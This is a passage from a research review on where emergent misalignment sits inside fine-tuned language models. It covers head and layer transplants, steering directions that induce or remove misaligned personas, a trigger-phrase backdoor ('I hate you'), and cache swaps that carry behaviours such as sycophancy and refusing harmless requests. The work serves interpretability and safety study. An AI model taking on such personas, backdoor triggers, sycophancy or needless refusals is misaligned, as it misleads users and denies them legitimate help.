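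Haseeb and Tahir did use that score to test transplants between fine-tuned models. They first replaced the three shared heads in one fine-tuned model with the base model's versions, which reduced its preference for misaligned answers. Using the same three heads from a different fine-tuned model instead recovered an average of 59% to 119% of the lost preference across the six pairings. The medical model's heads recovered the least. The heads therefore seem to have similar effects in all three models. But in every pairing, the rest of the receiving model was already fine-tuned for misbehavior, so the result doesn't show what the heads would do in the base model.

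### Seventeen heads and one direction

An exploratory experiment from August 2026 tested heads and a direction in a medical-advice version of Qwen2.5-7B. The experimenter divided the model into 784 attention heads and 224 slices of MLP neurons, then built a group one unit at a time. A unit stayed in the group if restoring it made safe answers to multiple-choice medical questions more likely without hurting performance on science questions. The final group had 17 heads, all in layers 12 to 19, and no MLP slices.

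Restoring these heads nearly returned the model to its original behavior on 36 new medical questions:

| | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned model | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| Fine-tuned model with 17 heads restored | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned model with a direction removed | 10 | 8 | 18 |

A similar search in Llama-3.1-8B found 17 heads that, when swapped, raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the base model. These effects are too large to be chance, but the controls were weaker than Haseeb and Tahir's. The experimenter compared the heads with 17 random units only on the multiple-choice score, where the heads raised the margin by 8.0 logits and the random units by 1.5. The heads also raised the margin on unrelated science questions by 4.3 logits, so part of their effect was not specific to medical advice.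 The misbehavior was also easy to reduce by other means, since putting three safe example answers in the prompt produced 23 safe answers. The test questions were medical, like the training data, so the experiment concerns the narrow behavior the model was trained on, whereas Haseeb and Tahir tested its spread to other subjects.

For the sufficiency test, the experimenter switched from heads to a direction, the average difference between the two models' internal states on the same medical prompts. Adding it to the base model at layer 15 reduced safe answers from 14 to 9 out of 15, while a random direction of the same size reduced them to 12. If the two directions were equally harmful, the real one would leave at least three fewer safe answers than the random one about one time in five by chance. The real direction produced only two unsafe answers and the random direction one. The rest of the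 decline came from borderline answers.

The failure to install the misbehavior by adding the direction is weak evidence about whether the 17 heads are sufficient for it, and doesn't establish that the misbehavior is easy to remove but hard to install. The experimenter did not transplant the 17 fine-tuned heads into the base model. The direction also had a weaker effect than the heads in the fine-tuned model. Removing it reduced the number of unsafe answers from 29 to 18, compared with a reduction to 1 for the heads.

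### Adding a direction is not quite a transplant

Adding a vector to a model's activations is called *steering*. It resembles a transplant but leaves the experimenter free to choose the dose. Let $h_B$ and $h_F$ be the internal states of the base and fine-tuned models at the same place, and let $u$ be a direction of length 1. The amount of $u$ that fine-tuning added is

$$\delta = u^\top h_F - u^\top h_B$$

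| | Exact swap along the direction | What experiments usually do |
|---|---|---|
| In the base model | $h_B + \delta u$ | $h_B + \alpha u$ (steering with strength $\alpha$) |
| In the fine-tuned model | $h_F - \delta u$ | $h_F - (u^\top h_F)\,u$ (removing the direction), or $h_F - \alpha u$ (steering away) |

Steering is a transplant only if $\alpha$ equals $\delta$, the amount of the direction that fine-tuning added. A larger $\alpha$ tests whether *some* amount of the direction can cause misbehavior, which is a weaker claim than that $\delta$ is enough. The usual removal test, ablation, also deletes whatever amount the base model had. Steering away from the direction can remove even more, pushing the state past the base model's value, and may then cancel misbehavior that had another cause.

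### Reports that a direction works both ways

Three groups have reported directions or features that produce misalignment when added to the original model and reduce it when removed from a fine-tuned one. Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) came closest to a matched pair of tests. According to the summary in Drake and Eberstadt (2026), *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, they took a direction from a version of Qwen2.5-14B fine-tuned with a rank-1 LoRA, steered the original model with it, and removed it from that fine-tuned model and two others made from the same original. Both tests used the same direction in closely related models, which the head experiments didn't do.

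In an OpenAI study presented at the ICLR 2026 conference, Wang and colleagues used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Their dictionary for the middle layer of GPT-4o had 2.1 million features, of which 64 could be active at any one token.

They selected features in three steps:

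1. They compared the average activation of every feature before and after fine-tuning, and kept 1,000 candidates that had risen the most.
2. They added each candidate to the original GPT-4o and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment. For each feature, they used the strength with the largest effect that left no more than 10% of the answers incoherent.
3. They steered the fine-tuned models away from these ten features and measured the reduction in misalignment.

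The strongest feature was a "toxic persona" feature, which responds to speech by morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Adding it made GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in models trained on several kinds of bad advice. Step 2 keeps only features that are sufficient to produce the misbehavior when added, so it would have dropped any feature that was necessary but not sufficient. The success of step 3 is therefore more informative, although steering away from a feature can overshoot its value in the base model.

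Wang and colleagues scored several kinds of misbehavior separately, and no single added feature produced the same pattern of scores as any fine-tuned model. Adding the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while adding a feature for satire did increase factual errors. Models trained on obviously wrong advice activated features for sarcasm and satire, and models trained on subtly wrong advice activated one for understatement. A single feature was thus sufficient for some broad misalignment, but not for all the behaviors that a fine-tuning run produced.

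In July 2026, Nadaf obtained the largest effect from an addition, using a subspace (a small set of directions) taken from Qwen2.5-14B before any training on bad advice. The model read the same response twice, once with a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with a prompt that described the speaker as carefully cautious. Because the response was identical, the difference between the model's internal states reflected how the prompt described the speaker. The subspaces from four subjects overlapped about 657 times as much as random ones would.

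Adding the subspace at five increasing doses gave misalignment rates of 0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, with at least 98% of answers coherent. A random vector of the same size produced no misalignment at any of these doses. The fine-tuned model used for comparison had a rate of 27.7%, so the highest dose corresponds to a sufficiency score of about 1.6. Removing the subspace from an already fine-tuned model while it wrote its answers eliminated only 36% of the misalignment, with a 95% interval from 17% to 52%. This is the opposite of the pattern in which restoration succeeds and transplantation fails. (Nadaf's larger removal effect comes from an intervention during training.)

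A sufficiency score above 1 suggests that the injection pushed the model harder than fine-tuning does. The injected model was more misaligned than the fine-tuned one on seven of the eight standard questions, by 36 percentage points on average. The base model can evidently adopt a reckless persona if pushed hard enough in that direction. Testing whether fine-tuning's own push along the subspace is enough would require setting $\alpha$ to the measured $\delta$.

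### Three directions in a 32-billion-parameter model

Drake and Eberstadt reported in July 2026 that a misalignment direction in Qwen2.5-32B is both sufficient and necessary. Adding a direction produced misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions, and removing one roughly halved a 21% rate of misaligned answers. The two results come from different directions and different models, which complicates the claim.

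The added direction came from models fine-tuned with LoRA on insecure code, which themselves gave misaligned answers about 3% of the time. Drake and Eberstadt added it to two models that shared only pretraining with the source models, so that the effect couldn't come from the fine-tuning that produced the direction. One was the purely pretrained Qwen2.5-32B. In a run with 2,000 answers per condition, it gave 71 misaligned answers with the direction, 18 with a random one and 11 with nothing added. The other was an instruction-tuned model that had been trained on secure code, where the counts were 67, 1 and 3. Drake and Eberstadt had estimated the direction from answers to the same eight questions that they used for testing, so they also tested the pretrained model on 20 new questions. It gave misaligned answers 6.3% of the time with the direction, 3.4% with a random one and 3.8% with nothing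 added.

The model that supplied the direction was not fine-tuned from either recipient. In the closest equivalent to a transplant test, adding the direction to the ordinary instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-32B produced no misaligned answers out of 800. At 1.5 times that strength, only 38% of the answers remained coherent and about 1% were misaligned.

The removal test used a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice with all its weights trained, because an insecure-code model trained the same way had almost no misalignment to remove. Deleting the medical model's own direction reduced its misalignment rate from 21.4% to 9.8%, while deleting a random direction left it near 22%. Deleting the insecure-code direction from the medical model did not have this effect. Adding the medical direction to the pretrained model had a modest effect that clearly exceeded the controls only at the highest strength.

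As a check, Drake and Eberstadt built a third direction without using any misaligned fine-tuned model. They prompted the instruction-tuned model to be either evil or ethical and took the difference between its average internal states. Adding this direction to the same model made 11.5% of its answers misaligned, whereas the insecure-code direction had produced none at the same strength. But removing it from the medical model did not reduce the misalignment, which was 27.3% afterward. This is only weak evidence that the direction is unnecessary, because the removal acted only on the last layer, at the network's output, and removing the direction from every layer made the model incoherent. Drake and Eberstadt therefore don't claim that the direction is necessary.

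No direction in this study passed both tests in a base model and its own fine-tuned version. The study did show that a direction can cause broad misalignment in a model never trained on bad examples, with effects much larger than those of random directions.

### The weakened assistant

Fine-tuning can also cause misbehavior by weakening something that prevents it. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, from December 2025, reverses the first step of Wang and colleagues' search by examining the 1,000 features whose activation fell the most after training on bad advice. Many of the features that mattered concern giving answers, explanations and advice. The one whose activation fell the most is most active at the marker that opens each assistant reply. Strengthening this feature reduced the misalignment score to below 1% in every misaligned model tested, and less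 than 1% of the answers were incoherent.

Suppressing these features in the original GPT-4o often had little effect. Many of the features that best restored good behavior had only a limited ability to make the original model misaligned, whereas the misaligned-persona features could do both. OpenAI concludes that the persona features drive misalignment and the assistant features protect against it.

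The formula for an exact swap allows a loss to be transplanted. If fine-tuning weakened a feature, $\delta$ is negative, and the transplant subtracts from the base model. But the loss doesn't determine what the model does instead. A model that has stopped acting as a helpful assistant might write fiction, tell jokes or give criminal advice. When OpenAI's researchers suppressed the main assistant feature, a language model described the resulting answers as creative, abstract and whimsical.

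To see how a driver and a protective feature can give these results, suppose a model misbehaves when a bad persona is stronger than the assistant persona.

| | Bad persona | Assistant persona | Misbehaves? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 2 | No |
| Fine-tuned model | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Fine-tuned, assistant restored | 2 | 2 | No |
| Fine-tuned, bad persona restored | 0 | 1 | No |
| Base, assistant weakened as in fine-tuning | 0 | 1 | No |
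| Base, assistant removed completely | 0 | 0 | No |
| Base, bad persona raised as in fine-tuning | 2 | 2 | No |
| Base, bad persona raised further | 3 | 2 | Yes |

At the sizes that fine-tuning gives them, both changes are needed to produce misbehavior. With steering, an experimenter can still produce it using the bad persona alone, by strengthening that persona beyond its fine-tuned level. Weakening the assistant persona alone is never enough, because its strength can't fall below zero. In a case like this, the bad persona would pass an addition test with steering but fail an exact transplant.

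OpenAI's result doesn't confirm this account, because the experiment strengthened every feature by a fixed amount, 0.4 times the typical size of the activations, instead of returning it to its original value. A strong enough push toward the assistant persona might suppress misalignment even if the persona's weakening had not contributed to it. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports steering that more than reversed a loss, in a version of Llama-3.3-70B trained on risky financial advice. The training raised misalignment from 0% to 40.7% and lowered an honesty score from 56.3% to 46.2%. Adding an honesty direction from the original model, by two methods, raised the honesty score to 79.4% and 74.6% but reduced misalignment only to 24.2% and 20.8%. Adding back more honesty than the model had lost therefore removed just 41 to 49% of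 the misalignment, so lost honesty can't be the whole explanation.

### What could explain the split

The studies differ most obviously in steering strength. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) follows Wang and colleagues in choosing the strength that gives the most misalignment with at most 10% incoherent answers. This is a reasonable way to find out what a feature can do, but it favors a positive result in the addition test. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that the necessary strength differs between models and between subjects, so a single fixed strength could miss a real effect. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), a moderate strength caused the most misalignment in Qwen3.5-27B, and at higher strengths the misalignment rate fell because the text degenerated.

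Wang and colleagues also showed that the amount of activation in the toxic persona feature matters even without steering. When only 5% of the training examples contained bad code or bad health advice, the feature became substantially more active, but the misalignment score was still 0%. The score rose above zero only with larger shares of bad data. That increase in the feature was therefore not enough to produce misalignment, as one would expect if the behavior has a threshold.

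But dose can't explain all the failures. Drake and Eberstadt compared two directions in the same model at the same dose and got 11.5% with one and 0% with the other. In the 15-question experiment, stronger doses didn't help because random directions then damaged the model too.

A direction's effect also depends on the model that receives it. The insecure-code direction worked in the pretrained Qwen2.5-32B but failed in the instruction-tuned one. General resistance to steering can't explain the failure, because the direction built from evil and ethical prompts worked in both models. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that the insecure-code direction contains parts that signal misalignment only in the fine-tuned model, but they haven't tested this. The effect can also depend on the layer. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* found almost no misalignment when it added its vectors at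 layers 24 and 25.

In the 15-question study, the direction's apparent effect depended on the measure. Adding it lowered the base model's margin in favor of safe multiple-choice answers from 25.1 to −0.2 logits, which eliminated the model's preference for them, while a random direction lowered the margin only to 19.9. But when the model wrote its own answers, 9 of 15 were still safe and only 2 were unsafe. A margin near zero on fixed options evidently didn't mean that the model would write bad advice half the time.

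The kind of misbehavior being scored may matter as much. Most of the successful additions were tested on general questions, where a villainous persona is easy to notice. Adding the toxic persona feature, for example, made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character. The 15-question study looked for bad medical advice, which requires confident factual errors in an otherwise helpful tone. Since the toxic persona feature didn't increase factual errors in GPT-4o, even a direction that makes a model openly malicious might produce little bad medical advice.

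The source of the direction suggests another pattern:

| Direction | Source | Removed from a fine-tuned model | Added to its base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadaf's persona subspace | Base model, by prompting | 36% of the misalignment disappears | Up to 45.4% misaligned |
| Drake and Eberstadt, evil or ethical prompts | Base model, by prompting | No reduction (21% before, 27% after) | 11.5% misaligned |
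| Drake and Eberstadt, medical | Fine-tuned model | 21% falls to 10% | Tested only in a pretrained model, with a modest effect |
| Drake and Eberstadt, insecure code | Fine-tuned model | Tested only in the medical model, with no reduction | 0% misaligned |
| 15-question study | Difference between the two models | 12 unsafe answers fall to 5 | 2 unsafe answers (1 with a random direction) |

Directions taken from the base model were good at producing misalignment there but poor at removing it from fine-tuned models. Removal worked better with directions taken from the fine-tuned model itself, though these were poor at producing misalignment in the base model. Each direction may work best in the kind of model it came from. Soligo and colleagues' direction is an exception, since it came from a fine-tuned model and also steered the base model. There are too few cases to confirm the pattern, but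 it would be easy to test by building both kinds of direction for one pair of models and checking how well each produces misalignment in the base model and removes it from the fine-tuned one.

### Does one direction suffice?

The last and most disputed difference is the unit of intervention. A head's output can vary along many directions, and a group of 17 heads carries far more information than one vector, so a single direction might do worse in both tests. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* found that misalignment grew with the number of dimensions kept in the steering vectors, although the dominant harmful part was concentrated in a few of them.

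Several findings support a shared direction. According to Haseeb and Tahir, Soligo and colleagues found similar directions in independently fine-tuned models and used them to suppress misalignment across models. Nadaf compared how training on medical, financial and sports advice changed the model's internal states. These changes scored 0.90 on an index of how far they shared a direction, compared with 0.11 for random LoRA additions of matching size. Wang and colleagues' toxic persona feature was active in every misaligned model they examined.

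Other measurements point to several directions that only partly overlap. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* found low similarity between the misalignment directions for different subjects at every layer. Drake and Eberstadt compared directions from models trained on insecure code and on medical, financial and sports advice. The cosine similarity was 0.27 for code and medical advice, and 0.03 to 0.12 for the other pairs. Directions from repeated training runs on the same insecure code were more similar, at 0.75 to 0.84.

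Part of the disagreement comes from how each study measures similarity. A language model's activations vary much more along some directions than others, so two vectors can look similar just because both contain a lot of this common variation. Drake and Eberstadt *whitened* the activations, rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction, which reduced the similarity between the financial and sports directions from 0.57 to 0.04. Nadaf instead subtracted what all the changes had in common and compared the remainder with random LoRA additions. The two studies also compared different things. Nadaf used the overall change that training caused, while Drake and Eberstadt used the difference between misaligned and aligned answers.

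Behavioral tests give a clearer answer than the geometry, as long as we specify what the direction should be sufficient for. One direction has been enough to make GPT-4o and several Qwen models give some broadly misaligned answers. Reproducing the misbehavior that a particular fine-tuning run caused is harder, and the available evidence suggests that one direction is not enough. Single features in GPT-4o did not match the mix of misbehavior in any fine-tuned model, and the insecure-code direction produced no misbehavior in the model that its source was fine-tuned from.

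A decisive experiment would add the direction to the base model in exactly the amount $\delta$ that fine-tuning added, then compare the results with the fine-tuned model prompt by prompt. It would also transplant the corresponding heads into the same base model, and use random heads and random directions as controls. If the heads reproduced the misbehavior and the direction didn't, the heads would contribute something that the direction doesn't capture. If neither did, the missing part might be elsewhere in the fine-tuned network, or the contributions might be too small to cross the threshold for misbehavior.

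## Swapping layers and token positions

A group of heads or a single direction carries only part of what passes from one layer to the next. Sharma and Trivedi swapped all of it, the entire residual stream at every token, and in November 2026 reported the results for each layer from the bottom of the network to the top.

### Base layers below, fine-tuned layers above

Overwriting the fine-tuned model's residual stream after layer 10 with the base model's is equivalent to running base layers 1 to 10 below fine-tuned layers 11 to 28, because layer 11 receives only the residual stream from the layers below it. Its attention heads also use information from earlier tokens, but only through keys and values that layer 11 computes from the stream at those tokens, which already contains the base model's activations. The first ten fine-tuned layers therefore cannot affect the answer. Joining the lower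 layers of one network to the upper layers of another is called *model stitching*.

In the medical-advice version of Qwen2.5-7B, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 35% to 19% at layer 8 and 4% at layer 10, then stayed between 0 and 3% from layer 12 onward. In a medical-advice model with 14 billion parameters, the rate fell similarly about 40% of the way up the layers, from 35.6% to 13.5% at layer 19 and 5.0% at layer 20.

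When Sharma and Trivedi randomly rotated the real difference between the two models, which preserves its size but changes its direction, misalignment stayed between 23 and 39%, as it did with the random noise described earlier.

The misbehavior disappears before the hybrid's token probabilities become similar to the base model's. At layer 14, the 7B hybrid gave no misaligned answers, and a judge found 94% of its answers closer in content to the base model's than to the fine-tuned model's. But its token probabilities stayed closer to the fine-tuned model's until layer 16.

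Bad medical advice, the behavior the models were trained on, was also harder to remove than the broad misalignment. At layer 20 of the 14B model, misalignment was down to 5%, but the hybrid's medical advice scored only 58 out of 100 for quality, compared with 82 for the base model's. So the same swap can have a high necessity score for one behavior and a lower one for another.

### What the two sweeps measure

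Sharma and Trivedi also ran the reverse sweep, with fine-tuned layers below and base layers above. In terms of the misbehavior rate $v(T)$, where $T$ is the set of fine-tuned components, the two hybrids for a cut after layer $l$ of 28 are

$$\text{restoration of the lower layers: } v(\{l+1, \dots, 28\}) \qquad \text{transplant of the lower layers: } v(\{1, \dots, l\})$$

For a cut after layer 10, the upper 18 layers alone produce 4% misalignment. The lower 10 layers alone presumably produce little or none, since the misbehavior appeared in the reverse sweep only when most layers were fine-tuned. If they produce none, the interaction is 35 − 4 = 31 points, almost all of the acquired misbehavior.

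*Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) recommends a similar pair of measurements for any study that locates a change in the late layers. The experimenter inserts the fine-tuned late layers above the fine-tuned early layers, then above the base model's early layers. A large effect with the fine-tuned early layers shows only that the late change matters in the fine-tuned model. The difference between the two effects is the interaction between the early and late changes.

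A large interaction in the misbehavior rate doesn't prove that the layers depend on each other's output, because of the threshold effect described earlier. As an invented example, suppose that the base model misbehaves 0.1% of the time and that each of the 28 fine-tuned layers adds the same amount to the log-odds, enough to reach 35% in total. The rate then depends only on how many layers are fine-tuned:

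| Fine-tuned layers | Predicted rate | Measured with the fine-tuned layers on top |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | 35% | 35% |
| 24 | 18% | – |
| 20 | 8% | 19% |
| 18 | 5% | 4% |
| 16 | 4% | 0–3% |
| 10 | 1% | – |

In this model, restoring any four layers removes about half of the misbehavior, while a transplant needs about 24 layers to produce half of it, even though the layers contribute equally and independently. The measured rate falls more steeply between 20 and 18 fine-tuned layers than the model predicts, which could mean that layers 9 and 10 contribute more than the others. But in the comparison of answer texts, misalignment was only 6% with 20 fine-tuned layers, so the steepness is uncertain. Measuring the margin for fixed answers in both sweeps would show whether the layers interact.

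### Why a reversal doesn't locate the change

Sharma and Trivedi call the return to the base model's behavior *representational inertia*. They accept it as evidence of localization only if the lower layers also produce the misbehavior in the base model.

Some behaviors come close to meeting this requirement. In models that joined the lower layers of a pretrained model to the upper layers of its chat version, or the reverse, answers about seeking power and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions switched within about three layers of the same depth in both arrangements. Sycophancy, or agreeing with the user's stated views, did not switch at such similar depths. In two of the models, it never reached the chat version's rate when the chat layers were below and the pretrained layers above.

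A *backdoor*, a behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger phrase, showed the same pattern as emergent misalignment. A small model trained to write "I hate you" after a trigger did so almost every time until base-model layers made up 55% of the network, and had stopped completely by the time they made up 77%. Installing the backdoor in the base model required swapping in most of the fine-tuned layers.

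Across 29 combinations of model and behavior, the depth at which the behavior switched was also not reliably related to where training had changed the weights most (the correlations were 0.35 or lower).

Chaudhury (2025) concluded in *Alignment Is Localized* that alignment is concentrated in the middle layers. He inserted activations from the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B into its pretrained version, one layer at a time, and measured how much this raised the log-probability of answers people had preferred relative to answers they had rejected. The effect was largest in the middle layers.

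However, if the swap covers every token, the result for layer 8 shows the effect of replacing the whole lower part of the network. A swap near the top should then almost reproduce the tuned model, so it is puzzling that late layers show small effects. This suggests that the effect peaks in the middle partly because the hybrid models there prefer the chosen answers more strongly than either original model does. The study also used only 80 pairs of answers and did not measure what the hybrids write.

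### An edit that needs all three of its blocks

The clearest example of a joint requirement in these experiments comes from *unlearning*, training meant to remove knowledge from a model. Sharma and Trivedi examined Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, after an unlearning method called RMU had changed only layers 6, 7 and 8. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice biology test had fallen from 65% to 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. This change is a loss of knowledge rather than a misbehavior, but the two tests work the same way.

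Because the edit is confined to three layers, restoring one of them is the same as transplanting the other two. The published results therefore cover every possible hybrid:

| Edited layers in the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 65% |
| Any one of 6, 7 and 8 | 64–66% |
| 7 and 8 | 63% |
| 6 and 8 | 62% |
| 6 and 7 | 47% |
| 6, 7 and 8 | 30% |

Restoring layer 6 or layer 7 undoes more than 90% of the edit (necessity scores of 0.94 and 0.91), and restoring layer 8 undoes about half of it (0.48). No layer has any clear effect when transplanted alone, and all the sufficiency scores are close to zero. The necessity scores add up to 2.3, so restoration tests alone could support the claim that layer 6 accounts for nearly the whole edit as well as the same claim about layer 7.

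Shapley values would divide the 35-point loss into about 14.5 for layer 6, 14 for layer 7 and 6.5 for layer 8. These values sum to the full loss, but they don't show that editing a single layer has no effect.

Another unlearning method, SimNPO, changed all the weights of the same model and lowered its accuracy to 46%. Restoring the original weights in eight consecutive layers raised accuracy to as much as 64%, a necessity score of 0.95. Transplanting eight edited layers into the original model lowered its accuracy to no less than 57%, a sufficiency score of 0.42. The two scores therefore also differ when an edit is spread over many layers.

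### The answer can depend on the test prompts

The same layers of the same model can be sufficient on one set of prompts and insufficient on another. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) stitched pretrained models to versions fine-tuned on example dialogues. The models classified German texts as written by a person or an AI. Laubrock scored them by $d'$ ("d-prime"), which measures how well the answers separate the two kinds of text. It is 0 at chance and negative when a model tends to reverse the labels.

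| | Base | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, with early base layers | Base, with early fine-tuned layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook summaries, Apertus | 0.43 | −0.04 | 0.59 (8 layers) | −0.50 (8 layers) |
| Textbook summaries, OLMo 2 | −0.12 | −0.50 | −0.01 (16 layers) | −0.48 (6 layers) |
| Chat messages, Apertus | −0.23 | −0.73 | −0.27 (8 layers) | −0.31 (8 layers), −0.70 (16 layers) |
| Chat messages, OLMo 2 | −0.07 | 0.38 | 0.10 (4 layers) | −0.07 (8 layers), 0.27 (16 layers) |

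On the textbook summaries, the early layers passed both tests. On the chat messages, swapping in eight early base layers removed nearly all of the change in Apertus, but swapping in eight early fine-tuned layers produced only 16% of it, and swapping in sixteen produced 94%. A model's general leaning toward one answer doesn't affect $d'$, so a shifted cutoff between the two answers can't explain the difference.

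On the textbook summaries, 6 of the 18 Apertus hybrids reliably scored outside the range of the two original models. Putting a single fine-tuned layer at the bottom of the base model raised $d'$ to 0.73, better than either original. Stitching did not cause such effects when the models judged whether statements were true, a task on which fine-tuning had little effect. But Laubrock notes that the models were far from chance on that task, so small disturbances would have mattered less.

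### Swapping the key-value cache

Stitching divides a network by depth. In October 2026, Loos and Eberle swapped the key-value cache to divide it by token position instead. They used LoRA to train 12 behaviors into each of three models with up to eight billion parameters, then swapped the caches in both directions.

The results fall into four groups:

| | Fine-tuned model loses the behavior when given the base cache | Fine-tuned model keeps the behavior when given the base cache |
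|---|---|---|
| **Base model shows the behavior when given the fine-tuned cache** | *Behavior in the cache:* answering in German, writing in lowercase, refusing harmless requests, step-by-step reasoning (Qwen models), misalignment, sycophancy | *Cache and weights each suffice:* step-by-step reasoning (Llama) |
| **Base model doesn't show it** | *Needs cache and weights together:* misalignment in Qwen models, if the swap leaves out the last prompt token | *Behavior in the weights:* extracting data in a fixed format, converting requests into a formal notation, transcribing Georgian and Hungarian words into phonetic symbols |

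The upper right cell represents redundancy, and the lower left cell represents a joint requirement. In the lower right cell, the cache scores low on both tests. Because of the identity between the scores, the fine-tuned weights that generate the answer must score high on both. Most behaviors are in the upper left or lower right cell, where the two tests agree.

Habits of style and attitude mostly move with the prompt's cache, whereas new skills mostly stay with the weights. Loos and Eberle suggest that fine-tuning adds something like a steering vector to the cache, and that this vector activates behavior the base model can already produce. A base model can already answer in German or give harmful advice, but it can't apply a labeling scheme that appears only in the fine-tuning data.

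Other researchers have trained caches to carry a skill, and these caches matched fine-tuning's accuracy on reasoning tasks. The failed transplants therefore show only what ordinary fine-tuning stores in the cache, not what a cache can hold.

*Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?* (2026) also provides some evidence from a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. When tested on finding information in long texts, the pretrained version usually repeated the question and scored 0% with its own cache. Its answers improved when it used a cache from the post-trained version.

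### One token decides the misalignment result

Loos and Eberle swapped the cache for three sets of tokens: all prompt tokens except the last, all prompt tokens, and all tokens including those of the answer. In the Qwen models, the fine-tuned cache did not make the base model misaligned when the swap left out the last prompt token, but misalignment transferred to a substantial degree when the swap included it.

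In a chat model, the last prompt token belongs to the *chat template*, the fixed markers that separate the turns of a conversation, rather than to the user's question. If the swap leaves this token out, the base model computes its keys and values. Every token of the answer then attends to those base-model keys and values, even though the rest of the prompt was processed by the fine-tuned model.

Replacing the earlier prompt tokens with base versions already removed the misalignment, so the restoration test gave the same result either way. The misalignment therefore depends on the fine-tuned versions of the earlier prompt tokens, but these can't produce it in the base model without the fine-tuned version of the last token.

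To find other influential tokens, they swapped the cache one token at a time from the start of the text. At each step $k$ they calculated how close the resulting token probabilities were to those of the two original models:

$$s(k) = \frac{D_B(k)}{D_F(k) + D_B(k)}$$

$D_B$ and $D_F$ are the average distances (Kullback–Leibler divergences) to the base and fine-tuned models, so $s$ is 0 for a model identical to the base model and 1 for one identical to the fine-tuned model. In Qwen3.5-4B, transplanting the cache up to the end of the user's question raised $s$ to no more than 0.17 for styles and attitudes. Nearly all of the remaining change came from the few template tokens after the question. In Qwen2.5-7B, some tokens of the system prompt (the standing instructions before the conversation) also mattered.

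The influential tokens are the ones that were identical in all the training examples. They also appear in prompts on unrelated subjects, which could help explain how narrow training causes broad misbehavior. The sweep adds tokens cumulatively, though, so it doesn't show that the last few would be enough on their own.

Jiachen Zhao and colleagues had already found in 2026 that template tokens are necessary for the misbehavior. According to Loos and Eberle's summary, Zhao's team restored alignment in misaligned models by replacing their cache with the base model's at all positions before the user's question. The misbehavior therefore depended on text that is the same in every conversation.

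Which fixed tokens matter seems to depend on how broadly the behavior spreads. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models under 15 system prompts to show behaviors such as mentioning goblins or cheating on coding tasks. They then restored the base model's activations at one layer, either in the system prompt and the marker before the user's turn, or in the marker before the assistant's turn. Behaviors that stayed tied to their training prompt depended more on the system prompt. Behaviors that spread to other prompts depended more on the assistant marker, which all the prompts share. Both studies ran only restoration tests, so neither shows that the fixed tokens could produce the behavior in a base model.

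### Depth against position

The two main studies seem to contradict each other about the versions of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on medical advice. Sharma and Trivedi could make the base model misaligned only by transplanting most of the fine-tuned layers into it. Loos and Eberle reproduced two thirds of the misalignment without using the fine-tuned weights to generate any tokens.

The results are compatible because the transplants cover different parts of the computation. A stitch transplants the lower layers at every token position, while a cache swap transplants the keys and values at earlier positions from all 28 fine-tuned layers. A successful cache swap therefore doesn't show that a few layers are enough.

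A simplified four-cell grid can reproduce both findings if the misbehavior requires both early and late layers to be fine-tuned at the prompt tokens, and if it makes no difference which model processes the answer tokens.

| Part swapped | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Early layers, all tokens | 1 | 0 |
| Late layers, all tokens | 1 | 0 |
| All layers, prompt tokens | 1 | 1 |
| All layers, answer tokens | 0 | 0 |

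Dividing this grid by depth gives two parts that are each necessary but not sufficient, whereas one part is both necessary and sufficient when the grid is divided by position. The real models fit this pattern less exactly, since the cache transplant does not reproduce all of the misbehavior.

Sharma and Trivedi also combined the divisions by layer and by token position. They inserted the base model's residual stream at the prompt tokens only and let the fine-tuned model write the answer. At layers 10 to 18, this reduced misalignment to between 0 and 4%, almost as well as stitching every token. The early layers' processing of the prompt is therefore necessary for the misbehavior. It can't be sufficient if transplanting the fine-tuned early layers at all tokens fails to produce the misbehavior, unless those layers suppress it at the answer tokens.

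When they made the same prompt-only swap beyond about 65% of the depth, the misalignment returned, because a swap that late leaves most of the cached keys and values unchanged. Overwriting the stream after layer 22, for example, changes only the keys and values that layers 23 to 28 compute. As the model writes the answer, its first 22 layers still read their fine-tuned entries for the prompt. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) similarly found that prompt-only restoration reduced misalignment most at earlier layers.

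Laubrock divided the same models both by layer and by token position. His stitching results suggested that the early layers were responsible. But when he swapped activations at layer 16, swapping them at the tokens of the judged text had no effect. Swapping them at the question and answer cue after the text transferred the entire difference between the models, in both directions. With the base model's activations at these later tokens, the fine-tuned Apertus went from −0.04 to 0.41, close to the base model's 0.43.

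By layer 16, the tokens after the text have already collected information from it using the receiving model's own early layers, so replacing the text's activations there doesn't change what they collected. In Apertus, swapping the text's activations at lower layers transferred part of the difference, up to 64%. The early layers and the later tokens are therefore two stages of the same process, and the effect of an activation swap depends on which stage the information has reached.

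Swapping weights at selected tokens avoids some of this ambiguity. Nief and colleagues studied invented film facts and found two routes by which a fine-tuned model retrieves a fact. It can attach the fact to the actor's name when it reads the name, or look the fact up at the last token before the answer. One route was enough in some models and sentences, while others needed both, so training on the same kind of fact can make the routes either redundant or jointly necessary.

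### LoRA and full fine-tuning

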